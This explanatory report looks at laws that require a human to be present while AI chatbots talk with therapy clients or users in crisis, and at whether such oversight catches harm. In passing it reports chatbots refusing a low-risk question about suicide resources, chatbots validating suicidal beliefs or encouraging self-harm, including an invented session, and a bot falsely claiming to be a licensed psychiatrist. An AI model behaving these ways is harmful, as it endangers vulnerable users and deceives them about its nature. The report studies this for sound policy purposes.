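# Rules that require a human to be present while an AI talks with vulnerable people, and whether they work

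## What a human presence rule is meant to do

A co-presence requirement lets an AI system interact with a person only while a responsible human is actively present in real time. Lawmakers have begun to write such rules for people they regard as vulnerable, above all clients in psychotherapy. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, a therapist may let an AI system hold a therapeutic conversation with a client only if the therapist takes part live. A related proposal would have a human take over from a companion chatbot, an AI system built to sustain an emotional or social relationship with a user, when the user is in crisis. Chatbots sometimes give replies that can hurt people, and both measures rest on the idea that a competent person who is present could stop or repair the harm.

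### One session, four forms of supervision

In an invented session, a woman with depression meets her licensed therapist by video while a therapy chatbot leads an exercise on negative thoughts in a shared text window. The client types that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot answers that this thought shows how much she loves them, and goes on to the next step of the exercise. By the time the therapist has read this reply, so has the client. The reply is warm and fluent, but it endorses a belief that a therapist would want to question, and it doesn't address a possible sign of suicidal thinking.

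Chatbots sometimes give harmful replies to users who express suicidal thoughts. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of twenty turns each between public chatbots and simulated users in suicidal crisis. They had a language model mark every reply for harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or deflecting. Companion apps, including a Character.AI persona called "Therapist", averaged 15.1 marks per conversation, against 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. The two safest systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, still received at least one mark in nearly half of their conversations. Every simulated user was in crisis, so these figures do not give the rate for an ordinary therapy session. In the logs of real conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots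 encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of the cases where a user had voiced suicidal thoughts.

A chatbot can also fail by withholding useful information. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND comparison in which ChatGPT declined to answer even a low-risk question about online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A supervisor has to notice when the chatbot leaves out something the person needs, as well as when it says something wrong.

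How much the therapist can do about the reply depends on where the therapist stands in relation to the conversation.

| Form of supervision | What the supervisor does | In the invented session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live participation | Takes part in the conversation alongside the AI and the client | The therapist can answer the client at once |
| Live watching | Follows the interaction as it happens and joins only if something goes wrong | The therapist reads along and must decide to break in |
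| On-call supervision | Does other work until an alarm or a request comes | The therapist learns of the reply only if software flags it or the client asks for help |
| After-the-fact review | Reads or samples conversations once they are over | The therapist finds the reply in a transcript, perhaps days later |

Colorado's rule requires live participation, and its definition of "synchronous" expressly excludes later review. Hospitals have long drawn similar lines for doctors in training. One residency policy separates direct supervision, with the senior physician physically present, from indirect supervision, with the physician reachable by phone, text or pager, and from oversight, in which the physician reviews the care afterwards. The policy does not distinguish watching from taking part. That distinction matters with a chatbot, because a therapist who is talking to the client has a reason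 to follow every line, while one who only watches may have nothing to do for hours.

Reviewing a session after it ends is too late to protect the client in it, but it can protect later clients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which means stopping or overriding a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns across many cases and then correcting or redesigning the system.

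### Who counts as vulnerable

Colorado's rule covers people in therapy. China's measures on AI companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, have separate articles for three other groups: users in crisis, minors and the elderly. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation, gives the full text. The article on crisis covers suicide and self-harm, and also requires the provider to step in when a user is facing or has just suffered a heavy financial loss. The psychologist Wang Zhechen of Fudan University told Xinhua, in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), that children and older adults are more likely to become attached to an AI because it is always available, patient and compliant.

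A provider can in principle establish a user's age beforehand, and a clinic knows who its clients are. But a crisis is temporary and can be detected only during a conversation, if at all. A rule that calls in a human only when a user is in crisis therefore depends on something, usually software, to recognise the crisis first.

### From presence to prevention

Back in the session, the therapist prevents harm only if four things happen in order. The therapist must be attending when the reply appears, rather than finishing the notes on an earlier client. The therapist must notice that the reply is dangerous, and must then act before the client takes it to heart or leaves the call. Finally, the action has to work. The share of harmful events that a supervisor prevents is the catch rate, and it is the product of four probabilities:

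catch rate = P(attending) × P(notices, if attending) × P(acts in time, if noticed) × P(the action works, if taken)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another. The event being counted is harm to the client, which a therapist may still prevent after the client has read the whole reply, by saying straight away that the chatbot got this wrong and asking the client about the thought.

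The chain puts in chronological order the conditions that theorists of oversight have set out. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a human can reliably avert a risk if four conditions hold together: an available action would avert it, the person can carry out that action, the person knows that the risk is imminent and what would help, and the person wants to help. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge condition further. The relevant information has to reach the overseer, who then has to detect the cue and interpret it correctly. "Notices" in the formula covers all three steps. In the invented session, interpretation is the hard step because the reply sounds kind.

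Some invented numbers show how the chain behaves. Suppose the therapist is attending at 70% of the harmful moments, notices 60% of the harmful replies that appear while attending, acts in time on half of those, and succeeds in 80% of the attempts. Then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.17

and a supervisor who never leaves the session prevents about one harm in six. None of the four figures looks scandalous alone. The product is low because every step loses some of what the previous step let through.

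The catch rate therefore cannot exceed its smallest factor. A therapist with a 50% chance of acting in time would fail to prevent half of the harms, even with perfect attention, perfect judgement and a remedy that always works. Improving some steps also helps more than improving others. In the example, raising attention from 0.7 to 1.0 lifts the catch rate to 0.24, while making every response timely, say by holding each of the chatbot's replies until the therapist releases it, lifts it to 0.34. To prevent nine harms in ten with four equally reliable steps, each step would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

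In practice, these factors vary. Attention tends to decline the longer a person watches for something rare (the vigilance decrement). People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias), which lowers the chance of noticing. The figure for attention also has to describe the moments when harm occurs. If a therapist is alert for the first half hour and tired for the second, their average attention is decent, but it overstates how attentive they are when a client raises the most serious problem at the end.

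The formula counts a harm as either prevented or not, so it ignores late interventions that may still make a harm less severe. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the severity of harms as well as their likelihood. The formula also ignores the damage a supervisor can do by stepping in when nothing was wrong. In *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study of rules that put people into automated decisions, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that efforts to catch more true cases typically raise the number of false alarms. A therapist who interrupts every second reply will catch many of the harmful ones, but the client will get nothing from the exercise.

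### What presence might do besides catching harm

Requiring a human to be present could make people safer even if that person catches few of the AI's mistakes, because the requirement might deter careless use. A therapist who must sit through every session with a chatbot, and whose licence is at stake, has a reason to choose the product carefully and to keep it away from clients it does not suit.

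A human presence rule also limits the number of AI sessions, because a licensed therapist can't attend as many conversations at once as software can hold. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role, in which humans are there to slow things down. Limiting sessions can prevent more harm than catching harmful events does. The number of harms that get through is the number of AI sessions, times the harmful events per session, times one minus the catch rate. If a rule halved the number of AI sessions and its supervisors had the catch rate of 0.17 from the example, harms would fall by about 58%, and 50 of those 58 percentage points would come from the sessions that never took place. This calculation overstates the rule's benefit if the missing clients turn to an unsupervised chatbot at home, and it leaves out any good the missing sessions would have done.

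Presence can also make someone accountable, though this is the most mixed of the benefits. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may fairly answer for an outcome if that human had the power, information, judgement and time to decide it. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who lacked these and takes the blame without having been able to change anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against "scapegoating", since arrangements that include a human often fail for reasons outside the human's control. In the example above, the therapist would take the blame for the five in six harms that got past.

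A human presence rule can also give the client direct support. A therapist in the conversation can comfort the client, pick up a theme the chatbot dropped, or simply be a person who is listening, even if the chatbot has made no mistake. Live participation offers this support throughout the session, while live watching and on-call supervision offer it only once the supervisor has joined. With transcript review, the client may never learn that anyone read the conversation.

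A drafter has to choose among these aims because they require the human to have different powers. Crootof and colleagues observe that a human meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a "liability sponge", who is there to absorb blame, needs only to be present. A rule that requires presence without stating a purpose can achieve only the aim that is easiest to meet.

### Nominal supervision

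Supervision is nominal when it meets the wording of a rule but is unlikely to prevent harm. The supervisor is present, but at least one of the four factors in the chain is close to zero, or several are low enough that their product is. The therapist may have the session open in one window and email in another. The screen may show a running summary instead of the chatbot's actual words. The therapist may see the danger but have no button to pause the chatbot, or may have the button but work for an employer who counts interruptions against staff. A log could record each of these arrangements as a licensed human being present for the whole session.

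No natural threshold separates nominal supervision from weak supervision, so whoever writes a rule has to decide what share of errors a supervisor must catch. Even supervisors with real authority can leave many errors uncorrected. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that automatically accused people of unemployment fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. When a human reviewer was involved, working on paperwork rather than a live chat with someone waiting for an answer, 44% of the accusations were still wrong.

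Badly designed oversight can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Gaube and colleagues warn that it creates an illusion of control, making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A clinic that trusts its supervisor to prevent harm may open the chatbot to clients it would otherwise have excluded.

### Why the evidence comes from medicine and driving

No known study measures whether requiring a human to be present with an AI makes clients safer. The rules are new, and the closest evidence, supervised trials of therapy chatbots, was not designed to compare kinds of supervisor. Other fields have longer experience with parts of this arrangement. Medicine has graded forms of supervision in which a professional answers for a trainee's work with patients, but the trainee is human. In partially automated cars, a machine performs the task while a person watches and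 must be ready to step in. Both settings differ from therapy, and Crootof and colleagues caution that lessons about humans in the loop depend on how urgent the decision is, what kind of harm is at issue, and what a doctor can do that a driver cannot.

One difference is that a driver may have a second or two to act before a crash, while a senior physician often has minutes or hours. A client in acute danger may act on a chatbot's reply the same evening, but dependence on the chatbot builds over weeks. The driving evidence is therefore likely to understate a therapist's chance of acting in time, at least for harms that build slowly.

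Harm from a chatbot conversation is harder to see than harm in driving or medicine. A crash is obvious, and a monitor or blood test often shows that a patient is deteriorating, but a client can take in a harmful idea, thank the chatbot and log off without any visible sign of harm. Nobody counts these harms systematically either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) relied on 185 self-selected reports because no surveillance data existed, and it did not claim to estimate how common such harms are or to establish that chatbots caused them. A therapist is therefore likely to notice a smaller share of harms than a physician or driver would. Therapists will also seldom find out what they missed, which makes it hard for them to improve and for anyone else to calculate what share they catch.

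Finally, drivers of partly automated cars can die if their attention lapses, which gives them a reason to watch the road beyond any legal duty. A therapist risks their licence and their client's welfare, but not their own life. If drivers stop paying attention even when their lives are at stake, there is little reason to expect better of someone who only watches a chat window. A therapist who takes part in the conversation has something to do at every turn, so figures on drivers' attention may be too pessimistic in that case.

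## What therapy and companion-chatbot rules require

Colorado's House Bill 26-1195 puts its presence requirement in a single clause and defines most of the words in that clause. The state Senate passed the bill 33 to 2 in May 2026, and the House gave it final approval 64 to 0. The governor signed it on 3 June and it took effect on 12 August, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026).

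The central clause forbids therapists from letting an AI system engage in therapeutic communication with a client unless the therapist, the AI system and the client are in "synchronous, real-time interaction". How the clause applies in a clinic depends on the definitions.

### Whom Colorado's rule binds

The duty falls on the professional, not on the company that makes the chatbot. It covers everyone whom Colorado permits to practise psychotherapy, including people who hold a registration or certificate instead of a full licence. When a company offers a chatbot directly to the public, no therapist is involved, so the clause does not apply. If the woman in the invented session ended the call and typed the same sentence into a companion app, Colorado's rule would not require a human to be present.

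The company does have duties under a separate consumer-protection section. That section prohibits anyone from using wording in an AI system's advertising, interface or output that presents the system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist. It also prohibits leading users to believe that their data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. These rules cover only how a system is presented, so a companion app that makes no such claims can comply without employing a clinician.

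### What counts as therapeutic communication

The act defines therapeutic communication as any verbal, nonverbal or written interaction in a clinical or professional setting that meets the state's definition of psychotherapy services. Examples include talking with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts and feelings, offering therapeutic strategies, responding to distress with empathy or reassurance, working out goals or a treatment plan, and giving feedback on behaviour. The definition excludes general wellness education.

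In the invented session, the chatbot tells the client that her thought shows how much she loves her family. This is reassurance in response to distress, so it clearly falls within the definition. Routine office tasks can raise harder cases. The act lets a clinic use AI for appointment reminders and intake questionnaires, so long as the software does not engage in therapeutic communication. If a client tells the scheduling bot that she is cancelling because she can't see the point any more, a bare confirmation would be heartless. But a sympathetic answer would closely resemble the empathy on the act's list, and no therapist is there. A cautious clinic would have the bot pass such messages to a person.

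How closely the therapist must be involved depends on what the AI produces. The therapist has to take part live in the AI's conversations with clients. For therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans, the therapist only has to review and approve them, and can do so alone. For notes, billing, progress tracking and similar tasks, the therapist only has to remain responsible for reviewing the output. The act doesn't explain why these requirements differ, but an obvious reason is that a therapist can correct a treatment plan before the client sees it, while a chatbot's reply normally reaches the client at once.

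### What "synchronous" demands

The definition of "synchronous" requires the interaction to happen simultaneously, with "active participation" between the client and the therapist, which excludes later review. The central clause adds the AI system as a third party. A therapist who talks with the client by video but never looks at the chatbot's window is therefore interacting live with the client, but arguably not in the three-way interaction the clause describes.

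The act does not define how much participation counts as active or specify whether it must last for the whole session. It does not require the therapist to read every reply, or the software to have a pause button. Its wording targets only the first of the four factors in the catch rate, whether the therapist is attending. It leaves the other three (noticing the danger, acting in time, and having an action that works) to the therapist's skill and the vendor's design.

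The act also requires written consent before a therapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session. The therapist must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for, and may not turn away a client who refuses. At first contact, the therapist must also give the client written information about the act's prohibitions. The act does not separately require consent to the chatbot joining the conversation, but a text exercise produces its own transcript, so a cautious clinic would ask for consent anyway.

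### Four cases

The simplest case is the invented session, in which the therapist talks to the client and can write in the shared window. This is lawful, and it seems to be what the legislature had in mind. If the therapist instead spoke only for the first and last five minutes and spent the forty in between on another client's notes, a licensing board could argue that active participation had lapsed. But the board would have no required minimum of participation to cite, and it would need evidence of what the therapist was doing during those forty minutes.

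A therapist who watches silently is in a worse legal position, even if they are doing a better job. If the therapist reads every line from another room, ready to break in, but never communicates with the client, then on a plain reading there is no active participation between them and the clinic is in breach. I doubt a board would accept the argument that reading along, ready to pause the conversation, counts as participation, because the rule requires participation "between" therapist and client, and the clinic's clients would never have heard from the therapist.

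The clinic could easily bring the arrangement closer to the rule's wording by having the therapist greet the client and post a remark every few minutes, but this wouldn't necessarily make the client any safer.

The third case is a therapist with ten sessions open at once. The act sets no supervision ratio, or limit on how many simultaneous interactions one supervisor may cover. A therapist who writes to ten clients in turn interacts with each of them in real time, for an average of five minutes in a fifty-minute session. A board could argue that someone reading the fourth window is not participating in the seventh, even if they wrote in it ten minutes earlier. The clinic would answer that the legislature could have set a limit and did not. Group therapy complicates the board's argument a little, because the act expressly covers work with groups, and one therapist, one AI system and ten clients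 in a single conversation look lawful. How many separate conversations a person can follow is an empirical question, but drafters who want a limit will have to include it in the law.

In the last case, the therapist assigns the same chatbot exercise as homework. The act does not apply to a therapist who uses or recommends a tool for any of many listed purposes, including "therapeutic homework", self-help, coaching, journaling and mood monitoring. The tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and it must clearly disclose that it is no substitute for clinical care. An exercise that otherwise requires a live therapist may therefore not require anyone to be present when it is assigned as homework.

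Whether the exemption covers therapeutic homework depends on what "treat" means. When a therapist assigns an exercise on negative thoughts to a client with depression, most people would call that part of her treatment. On that reading, the exemption does not apply, and the homework is unlawful because no therapist is present for it. But that reading leaves very little for the words "therapeutic homework" to permit, which is a reason to doubt it. Alternatively, the exemption could depend on the tool rather than the client, so that a general exercise app not intended to treat a disorder is exempt, whoever uses it. In that case, the maker's description of its product largely determines whether a human has to be present.

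The exempt purposes also include safety planning, in which clinicians help people at risk of suicide write down warning signs, ways of coping and whom to call. If the same two conditions are met, a chatbot could do this with no therapist in the conversation, although a live therapist would seem to matter most for these clients.

### The other exemptions, and the penalties

Colorado also exempts some tools if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, has authorised, approved or cleared them, or decided not to enforce its rules against them, for a use that includes delivering behavioural health interventions. Here too, the tool must not diagnose or treat a disorder. Oddly, this means a chatbot that the FDA had cleared to treat depression would need a live therapist, even though a journaling app that no regulator had examined could do without one.

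Two further exemptions cover training and research. Accredited programmes may use AI for teaching and simulation, provided nobody offers the system for use with clients. Therapists may also help develop, test or evaluate an AI system for research under an institutional review board, a committee that vets studies on people. The research exemption appears to allow a trial that compares live participation with looser supervision.

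A therapist who breaks the presence rule violates the state's professional licensing law, and the relevant board can discipline them. False claims about an AI system count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law. The act itself sets no fines for either.

It is less clear who is responsible for a defective product. According to the official summary, the act does not make therapists liable for defects attributable to a chatbot's developer or deployer. But in the text the Colorado General Assembly enacted, this protection is in the consumer-protection section and is limited to "this section". The presence rule is in a different section, which does not give therapists the same protection before a licensing board. A therapist who took part in the session but missed a harmful reply would probably not have broken the presence rule. A therapist whose software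 failed to show the chatbot's messages might have, and could not simply blame the vendor.

### How other states regulate AI therapy

Other states apply controls at different points. The table compares Colorado's law with three laws that *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes, and with SB 903, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

| Law | AI therapy conversations | Professional approval | Live presence | Disclosure or consent | Penalty |
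| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado HB 26-1195 | Allowed if the therapist takes part | For recommendations and treatment plans | Required | Written notice to clients; consent to AI recording | Licensing discipline; no fine in the act |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Banned | For treatment plans | Not a way to comply | Written consent to AI recording | Up to $10,000 per violation |
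| Nevada AB 406 | Banned | Providers must check AI paperwork | Not a way to comply | No claims that AI can provide mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah HB 452 | Allowed | Not required | Not required | The chatbot must identify itself as AI | Up to $2,500 per violation; court penalties up to $5,000 |
| California SB 903 (vetoed) | Allowed with approval or FDA clearance | Required | Not required | Consent to AI recording | Licensing boards' existing powers |

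Of these laws, only Colorado's makes a conversation lawful because a human is present. In Illinois, a therapist who sat through the whole invented session would still be breaking the law, because the chatbot held a therapy conversation with the client. Nevada bans companies from offering chatbots built to deliver mental or behavioural health care. A flat ban is easier to apply than a presence rule because an inspector does not have to judge how attentive anyone was, but it also loses any benefit a well-supervised chatbot might provide.

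Utah's law, at the other end, requires a mental health chatbot to identify itself as AI before first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. A supplier that files a thorough safety policy with the state's consumer-protection division gains a defence against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. Utah relies on users to be careful once they know they are talking to an AI, which is a lot to ask of someone in the same state of mind as the client in the invented session.

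News reports often call all the stricter laws bans. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. But Colorado therapists may use a chatbot in session, and Lopopolo describes a Tennessee law that bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, which is much narrower than a ban on AI therapy. The label is therefore not a reliable description of the laws in Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont. A clinic there most needs to know whether a professional's approval or presence makes an AI conversation lawful, and it would have to check the statute to find out.

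Some of these laws also restrict the software that on-call supervision needs to recognise a crisis. Illinois forbids AI to read a client's emotions, and Nevada forbids school staff to give an AI a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis. New York, however, requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm. These laws do not directly contradict each other, because the Illinois and Nevada restrictions apply to therapy and school counselling, not companion chatbots. But a drafter who copies a ban on emotion detection into a law that also expects a human to step in during a crisis may stop the software from alerting that person.

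### California's SB 903 and its veto

California came close to passing a law that would have required a professional's approval but not their presence. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill, SB 903, in January 2026. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show that amendments weakened it. The first version let a state department impose civil penalties and barred licensed professionals from allowing AI to make independent therapeutic decisions. Later amendments replaced the penalties with licensing-board jurisdiction and eventually allowed the restricted uses if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them. Padilla's office still presented the amended bill as a ban in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*.

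The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, required "review and approval by a licensed professional" before AI could make therapeutic decisions, interact directly with patients in psychotherapeutic communication, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions or mental states, or carry out triage and screening. A tool could interact directly with patients without that approval if the FDA had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. Unlike Colorado, California did not exclude tools that treat a disorder from its exception, so the same FDA-cleared chatbot for depression could have talked to patients alone in California but would have needed a live therapist in Colorado.

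It is much less clear what it means to approve a conversation than to approve a treatment plan. A strict reading would require a professional to release each reply before the patient saw it. That would go further than Colorado's rule in one respect, because the professional could stop a harmful reply before it did any damage. A loose reading would let a professional approve the chatbot for a patient once and be absent from later conversations. SB 903 allowed the licensing boards to adopt rules that might have settled which reading applied. Any state that borrows the phrase without such rules will face the same question.

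SB 903 assigned responsibility more carefully than Colorado's act. It applied to companies as well as individuals. An employer that required or authorised an AI tool would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully. A professional would have escaped discipline if the violation came solely from a feature they couldn't control in a tool their employer required. These clauses would have made it harder to use the professional as a "liability sponge". But the bill counted supervised trainees and social work interns as licensed professionals, so the person approving the AI's work might have had little experience.

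The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to the final version 40 to 0 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed with far more than that, but overrides are rare, according to GovBuddy.

Newsom objected to the breadth of SB 903's restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening determinations, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited further work on preserving professional judgement without the bill's full set of requirements. Under the bill, software could give a patient a standard questionnaire, score it by the published rules and send the score to a professional without needing approval. Approval was needed if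 the software used the score to judge how urgent the patient's need was or what care they should have. The veto is weak evidence about how California would respond to a presence rule for therapy conversations, because SB 903 did not contain one and the specific complaint that Nonalgorithmic reports was about screening.

Newsom also signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 that day, and both bear on the clinicians who supervise AI. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care, and bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to licensed professionals. It doesn't specify where or when a human must be present. AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software. Newsom said he vetoed it because it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical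 standards, which are outside that office's expertise.

Nonalgorithmic identifies a gap in these laws, which leave the judgement to the clinician but do not settle what happens when using it means resisting a system the employer has bought. If a therapist interrupts a chatbot ten times a day and the employer regards the interruptions as a nuisance, the therapist has a reason to let doubtful replies pass. A rule that only requires the therapist to be present does not remove that reason.

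### Companion chatbots: from takeover to referral

A companion chatbot usually has no therapist to whom a legislature could assign the duty, so a rule requiring a human to be present would have to make the operator supply one. Attempts to require this have made little progress.

China's regulators proposed the most direct version in their draft measures of December 2025, which required a human to take over the conversation when a user voiced an intention to commit suicide. Article 13 of the final measures, now in force, instead requires the provider to intervene and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This can bring someone to the user in person, which a remote moderator cannot do. But "intervene" is broader than "take over", so a provider could argue that an automated message and a call to a relative are enough, without any of its staff joining the chat.

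The change also shifts the work of responding from the company to the family. Under the draft, the provider would have needed people on duty whenever its users were awake, but the final text allows the responder to be a parent or an adult child. That relative has no training, may not pick up the phone, and for some users will be one of the causes of their distress.

California's AB 1988 became stricter as it was amended. One version required a 20-minute pause in the conversation, and a later one extended the pause until a human moderator had reviewed the case. In therapy terms, this is on-call supervision with a forced stop. Unlike an ordinary alarm, it prevents the chatbot from making things worse before the moderator responds. But it leaves a user who may be in danger waiting, and the wait grows with the number of cases in the queue. The moderator may also review the case without speaking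 to the user. How users respond to such an interruption is a separate question that needs evidence.

It is unclear whether AB 1988 became law, so a drafter should check its status before treating it as a precedent. The companion-chatbot bill that Newsom is known to have signed in September 2026 is SB 1119, which adds protections for minors and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent or guardian on the child's behalf. An audit can find a fault that recurs across thousands of conversations, which a moderator handling one case at a time might never notice, but it does not put a human in those conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*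 (Lecher, 2026) reports that the package of child-safety bills Newsom signed on 10 September also included limits on chatbot sessions.

The companion-chatbot laws already in place rely on referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires platforms to tell users they are talking to a chatbot and to remind minors of this every three hours. Platforms must also have procedures for preventing self-harm and for pointing users to crisis services, according to Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires the reminder for every user at the start of each session and every three hours after that. The chatbot must also detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis hotline. The state attorney general can fine an operator $15,000 a day, and the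 money goes to a suicide-prevention fund.

Under both laws, the human answers a phone line, works for someone other than the chatbot company, and gets involved only if the user calls. This may work well for people who are willing to ask for help, but someone who ignores the message and keeps typing is still talking only to the chatbot. Referral also doesn't address harmful replies that contain no sign of a crisis, such as one that encourages a lonely user to drop their friends.

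Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct (Tech Policy Press, *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*). In his veto message, Newsom warned that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (Newsday, 2025). SB 903, vetoed a year later, was also criticized as too broad. The two vetoes suggest that a presence rule limited to defined conversations or moments of danger would have a better chance in California than one that covers everything an AI might do near a vulnerable person.

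### Enforcement so far

The best-known enforcement actions have relied on older laws. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over claims that they marketed their chatbots as mental health tools. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine. According to Lopopolo, a state investigator posing as a patient found a chatbot named "Emilie" that presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. Pennsylvania asked the court to stop Character.AI from running its bots as medical providers, and the company had until 1 September to respond.

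In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children. State legislatures have kept writing bills, with more than 70 in 36 states in the first three months of 2026. Most would require only that a chatbot disclose that it is an AI.

The Texas and Pennsylvania cases are about what a chatbot or its maker claimed, which an investigator can document by opening an account and taking screenshots. A breach of Colorado's presence rule would be harder to prove because it would happen in a confidential session, the client may not know the therapist was supposed to take part, and the act does not require the clinic to keep a record of what the therapist did.

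## What a supervisor notices and misses

Colorado's act requires a therapist to take part in the conversation but doesn't specify what to look for. What to look for depends on whether the harm is an acute event, a single bad reply or something that builds slowly.

An acute event is a moment of immediate danger, such as a client typing that she plans to kill herself tonight. A supervisor watching live can notice this more easily than any other harm, because the client puts it into words and clinicians train for it. The danger is harder to recognise when the client only hints at it, like the woman in the invented session who types that her family would be better off without her.

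A single chatbot reply can do damage by itself, for instance by endorsing a harmful thought the client has expressed. To notice this, a supervisor has to read the chatbot's actual words alongside the client's last message. Omissions, such as failing to ask about suicide, are harder to spot because nothing on the screen shows that a question is missing.

Slow harm, such as dependence or a reinforced delusion, doesn't show in any one message. Suppose a man asks a companion chatbot every night whether his neighbours are spying on him, and it always answers with sympathy and a follow-up question. Any one reply could pass for good listening, but over two months the replies may turn his suspicion into a conviction. A moderator who covers a single evening would see nothing wrong, while a therapist who sees him every week might notice that he no longer mentions his friends.

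Live supervision protects poorly against harm that develops slowly, unless the same person supervises over a long period or also reads records of earlier conversations. The audit method in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) rates risk over a whole conversation, so it can reveal a pattern within one conversation but not one that takes weeks to form.

### How far clinicians agree

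Even an attentive supervisor has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and clinicians often disagree about that. Several research teams have asked clinicians to independently rate the same chatbot conversations, with no client waiting for them to act.

The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated an early set of simulated conversations on a four-option scale, and the analysis counted two of the options, "Missed Opportunity" and "Neutral", as the same answer. Even so, the clinicians' ratings matched only 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it took appropriate action.

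A later validation of the test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), found much better agreement. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was lower, at 0.55, in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), in which ten clinicians rated adolescent mental health conversations, three to a conversation. They differed mainly over whether a safety criterion applied. In a live session, that would mean one therapist hears a possible suicide risk where another hears ordinary sadness, before either has judged the chatbot's answer.

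Other results depend heavily on how strictly one defines agreement. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), ratings by two clinicians on the research team were within one severity level on 89 of 94 items. But one level may be the difference between interrupting and letting a reply pass. In the conversation audit described above, agreement between two raters on 104 items was only 0.31.

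These studies used different measures, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. Clinicians who agree can still be wrong, but disagreement limits their accuracy, because when two of them give opposite verdicts on the same reply, at least one is wrong by any single standard. A clinic can reduce the kind of disagreement that *SAFE-Teen* found if it writes down beforehand which client statements call for which response.

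Software may be a worse judge than the clinicians. An early version of VERA-MH's automated judge gave "Best Practice" in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians. It never used "Actively Damaging", which the clinicians chose 7% of the time. An on-call supervisor who relied on alerts from a judge that lenient would be unaware of many replies that clinicians object to.

### How attention declines during a watch

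During the Second World War, British radar operators on submarine patrol missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a task that Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second, and they had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in twenty minutes. About 1% of the movements were therefore signals, and recognising one took no expertise.

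*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the National Academies, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly for the rest. Across many later experiments, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A therapist who silently watched a fifty-minute session would probably reach the low point well before the end.

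People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, the first is a loss of sensitivity and the second is a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of experiments and find that observers' criteria often become stricter. Researchers still dispute how often sensitivity falls as well. Some apparent losses of sensitivity may be statistical artefacts, or may reflect periods when people had stopped looking.

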